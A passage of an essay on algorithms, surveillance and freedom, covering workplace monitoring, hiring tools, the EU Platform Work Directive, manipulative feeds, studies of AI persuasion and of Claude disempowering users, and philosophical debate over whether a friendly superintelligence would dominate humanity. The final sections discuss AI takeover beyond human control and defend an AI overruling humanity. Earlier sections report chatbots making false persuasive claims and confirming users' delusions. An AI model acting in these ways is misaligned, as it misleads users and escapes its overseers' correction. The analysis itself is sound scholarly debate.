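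The two groups had received their message in different ways, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 117 students under more similar conditions. The gap in ideas shrank, with an average of 6.2 in the AI group and 7.7 in the other. Students in the AI group also reported less autonomy, by 0.7 of a standard deviation. This statistically accounted for their extra criticism but not for their having fewer ideas, so the reason for that gap isn't clear.

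In the fourth experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. The researchers told them that either an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls, and that the purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their development. Both scales in the table run from one to seven.

| Purpose of the monitoring | Sense of autonomy (algorithm / human) | Intention to quit (algorithm / human) |
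|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 2.49 / 2.85 | 5.20 / 4.92 |
| Development | 3.18 / 3.03 | 4.34 / 4.55 |

People felt less autonomous when monitored by an algorithm than by a human, but only when the monitoring was used to evaluate them. Even then, the difference in intention to quit was too small to rule out chance. Among people monitored by the algorithm, using the monitoring for a purpose other than evaluation raised their sense of autonomy by 0.69 points, while replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator would have raised it by only 0.36 points.

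This helps designers less than it seems to, because Marta's scores help decide whether she keeps her job. Her employer can't truthfully call them feedback for her own development unless it stops using them to make that decision. That would require giving up some of its power over her, not just changing the wording on the screen.

Some of the reaction to software may also come from fear of error. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do, and one student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate". Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, likewise argue that judging work out of context shapes whether online workers comply with surveillance or resist it. They surveyed 435 people in Europe in three rounds. A perfect system that workers trusted would remove the fear of error,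 but we can't tell from these studies how much of the reaction would remain.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had better attitudes when organisations monitored more openly and less invasively, and that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. The version published in 2022, which covers 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found more stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. So better design seems to improve how workers feel about monitoring without removing the stress. But these studies covered real, fallible systems, and some of the stress may have come from the risk of a false report.

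Some workplace studies are more favourable to monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Both developmental and preventive monitoring were associated with better performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their abilities. An older paper, *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call quality was better where assessments were more frequent. Neither result comes from a randomised experiment, so employers that monitor more may differ in other ways too. Even if monitoring does raise output in some jobs, that benefit to the employer does not address Marta's complaint about what she loses.

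### Performing for a machine

Software often judges people before they have a job. Some employers make applicants answer set questions on video for an AI to score, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that these products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists who tested one product found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of a candidate's video raised the candidate's score.

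Narayanan thinks such a tool does harm even if it treats every race and gender alike. He argues that it harms candidates mainly by demeaning them, because their chances in life come to depend on performing for a robot and working out which tricks work on it. Employers mostly use these tools to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the software engineers who build them. As with Smart Check, a fairness audit of the tool alone would miss this inequality.

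Much of the indignity seems to come from how bad the tools are. Nobody could fool a perfect tool with a bookshelf, and candidates would have no reason to learn tricks. Hardly anyone feels demeaned when a machine marks their driving theory test, because the questions are plainly relevant and everybody takes the same test. An applicant with an unfashionable accent might much prefer an accurate ten-minute game to an interview with a snobbish manager.

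Perfect accuracy wouldn't change who has to play the game. The shop worker gives the company her time, and nobody there gives her any attention in return. The engineer gets a conversation in which he can ask what the job is like and decide whether he wants it. If employers gave everyone that conversation before making an offer, little of Narayanan's complaint would remain.

### Private government

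In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most workplaces are a form of government. In her sense, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private if those who give the orders don't have to answer to those who take them. American employers can usually fire people for almost any reason, including what they say or do outside work. Most of Anderson's examples don't involve sophisticated software. For instance, some Apple store workers spent up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for the company to search their bags.

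Software makes this kind of government cheaper, just as it makes state surveillance cheaper. Anderson would keep managers, but she wants workers to have enforceable rights and a voice in how managers run the workplace, like the voice German employees have through works councils and seats on company boards.

Many economists would answer that workers can quit. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote in 1972 that telling an employee which letter to type is like telling a grocer which brand of tuna you want, because either side can stop dealing with the other if it is unhappy. Anderson replies that this is like saying Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. She argues that a grocer who loses a customer loses one sale, while a worker who loses her job may lose her living.

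Pettit worries less about markets than Anderson does, though his account of the kind master might suggest otherwise. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), he argues that where a labour market works well, a worker doesn't depend on any particular master, because she can go to another employer if one mistreats her. Unlike the slave, Marta can leave her employer.

Gerald Gaus, a philosopher friendly to markets, argued in 2003 that Pettit's theory is really a critique of market society. The objection holds on Pettit's own terms. Marta's manager can put her on nights tomorrow, at will and with impunity. Competition for staff makes this less likely, but a master's kindness also makes interference less likely without making his slave free. If Marta refuses and leaves, she loses some wages, and Pettit counts such penalties as interference. The next warehouse may use the same scanner, and her manager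 there would then have the same power over her.

Pettit's best reply is that the manager's threat would be empty if workers lost nothing by leaving. Marta could refuse the night shift in the morning and start another job that afternoon. The manager would have little power over her, because he or she would control access to only one job among many. This seems right, but it applies only where workers lose almost nothing by leaving. In a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, people earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day in the past year without a proper meal because they couldn't afford one. People that poor can't easily give up two weeks' income.

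Yusuf is freer than Marta in one way, because he can keep two apps on his phone and switch between them in a minute. But if his ratings stay with the old app, he has to start again without them on the new one. A perfectly accurate record shared by all the platforms would solve that problem, but a driver with a bad record would then gain nothing by leaving. Even if everything in his file were true, every employer would already know about him, as with the workers on the British construction blacklist.

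So the chance to leave protects workers, but only those who have savings, unemployment benefits or other employers to turn to. For the rest, protection has to come from rules about how the company treats the people who stay.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets such rules for people who work through apps. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions that computers make alone, and the Dutch authority relied on it to fine Uber. The directive goes further by forbidding platforms to use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data while they aren't working or offering to work. Platforms may not use data to predict whether someone will join a union or to infer their health, religion or politics. They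 also may not identify workers by matching their faces or other biometric data against a database.

Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use, what data the systems take into account and how much weight the main factors carry. Job applicants must get this information before selection starts. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The staff who oversee the systems must have authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

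Some of these rules mainly catch mistakes, while others would matter just as much if the software never made one.

| Rule | Mainly aimed at |
|---|---|
| Review of a decision within two weeks | Error |
| Check on effects and equal treatment at least every two years | Error and bias |
| Human decision on suspensions | Mostly error |
| Written reasons | Error and power |
| Ban on certain data | Power |
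| Ban on putting workers under undue pressure | Power |
| Consultation before major changes to the systems | Power |
| Private channels where workers can talk to one another | Power |
| Right to take one's ratings to another platform | Power, by making it easier to leave |
| Presumption of employment | Power |

If Yusuf took detours and the published rules forbid them, a review will probably produce a clear letter confirming his suspension. The ban on certain data helps him more, because a platform that could correctly predict which drivers were about to organise a strike would be more dangerous to them than one that guessed badly. However, the ban does not stop a platform from using his past acceptances to work out the lowest fare he will take, though it would have to tell him it was doing so.

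The *presumption of employment* means that if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law treats her as its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This matters because the ban on undue pressure protects only employees, and platforms must consult only employees' representatives about new systems. The representatives can give their views but cannot veto a system. If a platform has more than 250 workers in a country, it must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help the representatives.

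The directive doesn't cover Marta, because an ordinary warehouse isn't a platform. A California law in force since 2022 is more relevant to her problem. It requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas and forbids quotas that stop workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Unions warn that some other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to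 implement law protecting delivery drivers*.

Germany hadn't published a draft, though its upper house, the Bundesrat, had urged the government to act and suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. The directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection as other workers, but lets each government decide how. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on subcontracting in German food delivery.

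## Feeds and assistants that shape people's choices

If the ride-hailing company correctly predicted the lowest fare Yusuf would accept, it could use that prediction to pay him less. After work, he scrolls through videos that another company has chosen by predicting what he will watch, and he asks a chatbot whether he should sell his car. Neither the video company nor the chatbot company can suspend him or cut his pay. But a company that predicts his behavior more accurately may also be better able to influence his choices, so greater accuracy could increase the harm.

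### From prediction to steering

A video feed usually chooses from hundreds of candidates. For each video, a model estimates the chance that a viewer will do certain things if they see it, such as watch to the end or leave a comment. The software multiplies each chance by a weight the company has set, adds up the results for each video and puts the video with the highest total first.

Suppose a company ranks videos by adding the chance that a viewer finishes each one to five times the chance that he comments on it. A video about fixing brakes, with a 60% chance that he finishes it and a 1% chance that he comments, scores 0.65. An angry video about a politician, with chances of 40% and 10%, scores 0.90 and appears first. All four predictions may be correct, but the angry video ranks higher because the company gives comments so much weight.

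Online advertising works in a similar way. A bookmaker offers the platform €1 per click and a bookshop offers €3. If Yusuf has a 2% chance of clicking on the bookmaker's advert and a 0.5% chance of clicking on the bookshop's, the bookmaker's advert is worth 2 cents to the platform and the bookshop's 1.5 cents, so the platform shows him the bookmaker's.

These are predictions of what Yusuf will do *if* a company shows him something. If they were perfect, they would amount to a list of every possible message and his response to it. The company could choose the response it wanted and look up a message that would produce it. The list would be no use to a political party if no message would make him vote for it. A good librarian could also use the list to find him a book he would love.

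A feed can also become more accurate by changing the person it predicts. After a month of watching furious videos, Yusuf may be angrier and therefore easier to predict. Hamilton cites an experiment on Facebook in which researchers altered how positive or negative people's feeds were, and their own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction. A company that judged its feed only by whether its predictions came true couldn't tell whether it had learned Yusuf's tastes or created them.

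### Manipulation and true reasons

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as influencing someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons the person can weigh, and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative.

Suppose a betting app correctly predicts that Yusuf will bet if he gets an offer when he is tired and short of rent. It sends him a free bet at one in the morning on the 28th. The offer is genuine, and the app treats users of every race and gender the same way. Yusuf has no better reason to bet than he had at noon, but he is worse at weighing his reasons. If the message included the line "We're sending this now because you make worse decisions when you're tired", he probably wouldn't bet.

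That suggests a rough test. An influence that works through good reasons should still work after the person is told honestly why they are receiving it, and manipulation usually won't. The test isn't perfect, because a mother can make her son feel guilty even when he sees what she is doing. But people usually don't see how companies choose whom to target, so the test works well enough here.

Perfect accuracy makes this kind of manipulation easier, because a system that predicted people perfectly would identify all their weaknesses. A fairness standard would ensure that the app exploited every group equally, but it would not stop the exploitation.

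A sceptic can answer that charities send their appeals at Christmas and children ask for money when their parents are in a good mood. Hardly anyone would object if an app used the same prediction to get Yusuf to go to bed. The sceptic cares about whether he ends up worse off. The European Union's AI Act is partly in line with this view, since it bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But even if someone bypasses Yusuf's judgment for his own good, he can still complain that the decision was his to make. This complaint is slight if he asked for a reminder to go to bed, and more serious otherwise.

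True statements can also mislead, and this is a harder problem. A political campaign might predict that a voter worries about crime and tell her about every burglary in her street, but not that burglary has fallen across the city. Every statement is true, but she ends up with a false picture. Barristers select facts too, but everyone knows which side they are on, and the other side also has a barrister. The voter may not know that the campaign chose these facts for her, and its opponents can't respond because they never see the message.

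### Do personal details make a model more persuasive?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

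When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as a human. Human debaters who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details shows what the details added. The original article reported a statistically significant advantage, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 48.7%, but with so few debates the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds.

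*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. On average, a conversation moved people's views by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point.

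| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Personal information | Six demographic facts | Initial opinion and the reasons for it; in some versions, also nine demographic and political facts |
| Measure | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | Agreement on a 100-point scale |
| Effect of adding the information | +48.7% | +0.43 points |
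| 95% confidence interval | −2.9% to +127.6% | +0.22 to +0.64 points |

Before the correction, the two results seemed to conflict. Now both can be true, because a small benefit from personal details fits the larger study and the smaller one doesn't rule it out. The larger study deserves much more weight. It tested three ways of using the details, and none added more than one point.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of the experiments, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Mistakes about people may therefore give them a little protection, which perfect accuracy would remove. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that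 explicitly used personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

Targeting helps only if people respond differently to the same message. If most of us find the same arguments convincing, even a perfect model of Yusuf would add little to a good model of people in general. But the models in these experiments had only a few facts and a few minutes to work with. A company with ten years of Yusuf's clicks might do much better, though we can't tell from these studies how much.

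Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a way to choose replies by their predicted effect. They trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for models whose weights anyone can download, and made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o. The gain for commercial models averaged only about 0.6 points. Predicting people's responses therefore helps a model persuade them, even when knowing who they are adds little.

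### Would a truthful model be less persuasive?

The most effective strategy in the British experiments was to instruct the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Models given this instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Many of the "facts" were false, even though the strategy resembles persuasion by reasons. One recent version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when it followed this instruction, compared with 78% when it followed others.

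The evidence suggests that a model that never produced false claims would not lose much of its power to persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people by offering many claims, some of which were wrong.

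A perfectly truthful model might therefore persuade people just as well. It would wrong them less, because it wouldn't deceive them, and some would end up better informed. But the company could still choose which side the model's facts supported. When GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and few people could think of that many for the other side during a chat.

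A month later, 36% to 42% of the change from talking to GPT-4o remained. But the researchers doubt that people outside a paid experiment will often have long political arguments with a machine. People are much more willing to talk to one about their own lives.

### Asking Claude what to do

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used Clio to study patterns without reading people's chats. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

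A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values. The researchers therefore had Claude rate the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe, and look separately for signs that it had happened, such as regret. In a check, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

| Kind of potential | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
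| Distorting beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 0.076% of chats | 0.048% of chats |
| Distorting value judgments | Claude declares that a partner is "toxic" and the user must leave | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorting actions | Claude writes every message to a lover, and the user sends them unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% of chats |

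Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million chats a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude.

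The researchers also looked at more than half a million chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Chats with moderate or severe potential got better ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average where there were signs that the user had come to believe something false, but well below average where someone had acted or made judgments against their own values. Some users who had sent messages Claude had written later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

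This is a problem for companies that train assistants on users' approval, because people may approve of answers that misled them. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training. On prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, selecting the answers the model scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. Among the chats that users rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common during 2025, though the researchers can't say whether Claude, its users or the kinds of chats people rated had changed.

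An assistant that was always right would remove the first kind of disempowerment, because it wouldn't confirm an imaginary conspiracy. It could also remove the other kinds, as the researchers define them. If Claude knew a man's values perfectly, it could write messages to his girlfriend that fit those values, and he would have nothing to regret.

Sharma and colleagues resist this conclusion. They say that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that substitutes its judgments for a user's risks disempowering her "however well-intentioned" it is. But their definition compares a person's judgments and actions with the values she has, regardless of how she arrived at them. If working things out for yourself matters too, the definition leaves out part of what they care about.

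### Doctors who get used to help

Studying doctors is one way to measure how help affects people's skills. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, but the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

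The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The centres did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and left them with spare capacity. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study didn't record how long they took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important and warns that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the statistics didn't correct for. The fall was also largest in the centres that had started with the highest rates, and those rates might have been returning to normal. Advanced adenomas were about as common in both periods.

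*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

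| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors lost no measurable skill, and the inexperienced ones found more while the AI was on. Their later advantage almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may become less attentive while they are used to having help, then recover once it stops. The evidence for any loss is still thin, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study.

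### If the advice were always right

Suppose the system marked every growth and never broke down. Patients want their growths found, and it makes no difference to them whether a doctor or the system finds them. A doctor might miss the satisfaction of spotting something difficult, but nobody would keep an inferior method for that reason. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. A lost skill isn't a harm if it was only a means to something people now get more reliably.

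One can make a similar argument about personal advice. *Autonomy* means governing your life by your own judgment and values, and ignorance gets in the way. A tenant who doesn't understand her lease may pay for repairs that are her landlord's job. If an assistant explains the lease correctly, she can decide for herself what to do. Rich people have long consulted lawyers and doctors, and few would say this makes them less free. A reliable assistant would give everyone else similar help, which might well be the largest gain in autonomy many of them ever had.

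John Stuart Mill considered a case like the perfect assistant in *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that someone might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgment, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also thought that judgment, like a muscle, strengthens only with use.

Mill's worry doesn't apply to the tenant. Once she understands the lease, she still has to judge whether a new boiler is worth a quarrel. The worry fits better when someone asks an assistant to choose her aims as well as the means to them. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband is asking it what to aim for, whereas a driver using satellite navigation has already chosen the destination.

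Even a perfectly accurate assistant may not be able to answer her. It could correctly tell her that she would be happier alone. But if she hasn't decided how much her happiness should count against a promise, there may be no settled fact about her values for it to report, because she partly settles them by deciding.

A person might need a year's thought to understand her reasons for a decision and be able to stand by them afterwards, even if an assistant could save her the year by predicting what she would decide. She loses something if she skips that year, but she may reasonably accept the loss, as people do when they join an army or a monastery and let others decide a great deal for them. How serious the loss is depends largely on whether she can start deciding for herself again.

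### Who controls the influence?

Hamilton argues that feeds and targeted adverts dominate their users because companies can interfere with people's choices at will and with impunity. He describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that adverts on a shared screen don't give away the surprise. He also describes a teenager who changes how she treats her friends to improve her place in Snapchat's friend rankings. Hamilton compares such people to a slave who flatters his master.

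These are weak examples of domination. The ring shopper has to make one extra click, and no one at the advertising company is trying to spoil his proposal. Hamilton's better example is TikTok's owners, who could promote or hide political posts, and no one could hold them to account. He accepts that recent research dispels some of the fear that feeds radicalise people, but says the power is objectionable even if the companies don't use it.

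Some kinds of influence don't count as interference in Pettit's sense. A feed that hides a candidate's posts can remove an option, and a campaign that misleads a voter with selected facts can misrepresent one, but giving someone a balanced set of true reasons does neither. Yusuf's free bet at one in the morning is clearly manipulative, even though it adds an option and misrepresents nothing. Republicans would have to widen their definition of interference to cover it, or admit that manipulation can be wrong without interference.

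Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, extends the argument from online platforms to AI systems in areas such as healthcare. She gives three reasons why the people who develop and deploy these systems dominate the people the systems affect. The developers make the important decisions, opaque technology makes it hard to hold them to account, and wider social and economic arrangements strengthen them while making it harder for everyone else to challenge them.

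Perfect accuracy would remove none of these. Opacity would matter less, since there would be no errors to trace, but Yusuf still couldn't see that the company had decided to count a comment five times as much as a finished video. Maas thinks better explanations and voluntary participation aren't enough, because neither gives people control. She wants designers to aim at non-domination from the start and to take account of law, politics and economics.

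An obvious objection to both Hamilton and Maas is that Yusuf can delete the app. Hamilton answers that leaving often requires large sacrifices. Someone who wanted to avoid Google's data collection entirely might have to give up email and shared documents, and perhaps their job. This is convincing for Google but much less so for a video app. Hamilton also answers that Yusuf would still live under politicians elected by people who watch the feed. Hamilton accepts that newspapers and television create the same problem. This second answer supports public control over powerful media in general, but it doesn't show that the app dominates Yusuf in his private life.

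Some companies let people keep using a service while switching off part of its influence. Many platforms have a "Not Interested" button, and Apple lets users ask apps not to track them. Hamilton counts these as partial protection. They could bring Yusuf close to the position of Andrea, who had Bob lock up her drinks on her own terms. But he would have to notice the influence and be able to switch it off without much trouble or loss. The company would also have to be unable to withdraw the setting. Otherwise he would be free of its influence only with its permission, just as Ben could drive to market only because the landowner allowed it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people some security of this kind by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling.

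If all these conditions held, a video feed would not dominate Yusuf, however well it predicted him. It might still waste his evenings, but he could stop it whenever he liked.

When people depend on an assistant, they find it harder to stop using it, and the company gains more power over them, even if the advice is always right. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked Claude whether to shower or eat first, and were distressed at the thought of losing access. They were legally free to close the app, but that freedom was little use to them. If the company later changed what the assistant recommended, people who had stopped judging for themselves would be the least likely to notice.

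A hospital can get into the same position. If the Polish results are right, the doctors' unaided detection fell even though they worked without AI on some days. The hospital could still cancel its contract, and the Norwegian results suggest that its doctors would regain their skill. Until then, they might miss more growths, and the supplier could factor that into the renewal price.

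## A friendly superintelligence

A hospital that depends on its supplier's AI can cancel the contract and let its doctors recover their skills. People might be unable to end their dependence on an AI far more capable than all of them together. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers took control we might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has since welcomed the idea, because a family pet is "taken care of all the time".

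A *superintelligence* is a system that greatly outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. Researchers who worry about one mostly fear that its goals will conflict with ours, and they call preventing this the Friendly AI problem. Suppose they solve it, and the AI is never wrong about what is good for people, favours no group and reliably serves everyone's interests. It cures diseases, prevents wars and otherwise leaves people alone.

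### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that we would be no freer than the slaves of a kind master. His argument has four premises:

1. We should want to be free.
2. To be free, we must have no master, meaning nobody who can interfere in our choices arbitrarily.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices, and we couldn't stop it.
4. Its friendliness wouldn't make this power any less arbitrary.

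If all four premises are true, even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, and we have a strong reason not to create one. Sparrow takes the third premise from the people he criticises. They believe a superintelligence could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they think it so important to make it friendly.

The fourth premise is the controversial one. Sparrow relies on an early definition of Pettit's, under which interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A friendly AI would interfere with us only when that was in our interests, but nothing would force it to track them, so its interference would still be arbitrary. Sparrow says that a dictator who interferes only for our good is still a dictator, and that power used in our interests is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

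Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool, like a civil service that consults them and then carries out what they decide. But he says that a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens who aren't convinced by its reasons must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could advise a superintelligence, but it could take that role away from them, as a king can dissolve a parliament.

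Some researchers hope for an AI that never wants to act against us. Sparrow replies that such an AI still could if it wanted to. He concedes that people would keep their freedom if the AI's design made it *impossible* for it to want to, but he doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also worries that we would lock in a mistaken idea of our interests, though that can't happen if the AI is never wrong about them. Finally, he suggests that a machine with such limits might not be an agent. That suggestion helps his opponents, because on Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate anyone.

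Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He says we couldn't look a superintelligence in the eye as equals and would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please us. Trying to please it would make sense if that made it less likely to turn on us. But if it is certain to stay friendly, we have no reason to do so, just as Ben has no reason to send a ham to a landowner who will never lock the gate.

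If a superintelligence poses no risk, the objection to it depends entirely on the claim that power matters regardless of how likely it is to be used against people. Kramer discusses a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but never does. If only the likelihood matters, a perfectly gentle machine takes away nobody's freedom.

The sceptic can even argue in republican terms. A friendly superintelligence could protect every worker from her boss and every wife from her husband, so people would have far fewer masters. Pettit wrote in 1997 that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could sustain the kind of republic he recommends. A republican should admit that this protection would be a gain. But the superintelligence would itself be a master that nobody could escape, and the protection would last only as long as it chose to provide it.

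### Should we want God to exist?

Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) replaces the AI in this argument with God. If we shouldn't want anything to have arbitrary power over us, and God has such power, then we shouldn't want God to exist. Luck expects many people to reject this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but would like there to be one. To do so, they have to find a relevant difference between God and the AI or give up one of Sparrow's premises.

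Luck borrows his idea of God from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. This God is all-powerful, knows everything and is free of irrational influences, and therefore always does the best thing. Luck then checks whether Sparrow's points about the AI also apply to God.

Like God, the friendly AI would interfere only for good reasons. But Pettit counts it as domination to act on your own view of someone's interests in place of hers, even if your view is better. God might consult people before interfering, but they couldn't remove God from power if they disagreed, nor could they look God in the eye as equals.

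Sparrow also doubts whether something that can't want to harm us is an agent. Luck points out that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, but you are still an agent. A perfectly good God can't want to do anything immoral, and philosophers don't usually think that this stops God from being an agent. So a machine that couldn't want to be unfriendly might be an agent too.

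This comparison may help believers more than Luck allows. Sparrow concedes that people would be free under an AI that was *unable* to want to act against their interests. If God is good by nature, God can't turn cruel, whereas a machine's goodness depends on what its engineers did. But the parallel still holds, because a God who can't do wrong can still overrule people for good reasons without their permission, and that is enough to make God's power uncontrolled.

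It matters less than it seems to, though, because nobody decides whether God exists, while a company that builds a superintelligence decides for everybody else that they will live under one. A believer who is content to live under God could still object to her neighbours appointing a ruler over her. Some people also hope there is no God because they don't want to live under such an authority, and they can comfortably accept Luck's parallel.

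### How free should we want to be?

Luck finds no difference that would exempt God, so he questions the first premise. He describes a future in which a superintelligence helps humanity invent technologies that make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, a superintelligence. If their own AI can't act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck says the AI that stops them is better, even though it dominates humanity.

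He concludes that we should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while someone can still stop us when stopping us is right. Some wrongs would still be allowed. It would be a mistake to overrule a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, but not to overrule one who burns the child with a cigarette.

The story shows that unchecked power can sometimes be worth having. But both futures have a superintelligence, and people used it to develop the technologies that corrupted them. Luck has shown which superintelligence to prefer if there is going to be one, but we could agree with him and still want there to be none.

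Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who defends some unchecked power for parents, but he admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are. Another difference is that childhood ends, and parents are supposed to raise children who can manage without them, whereas people might never outgrow a superintelligence.

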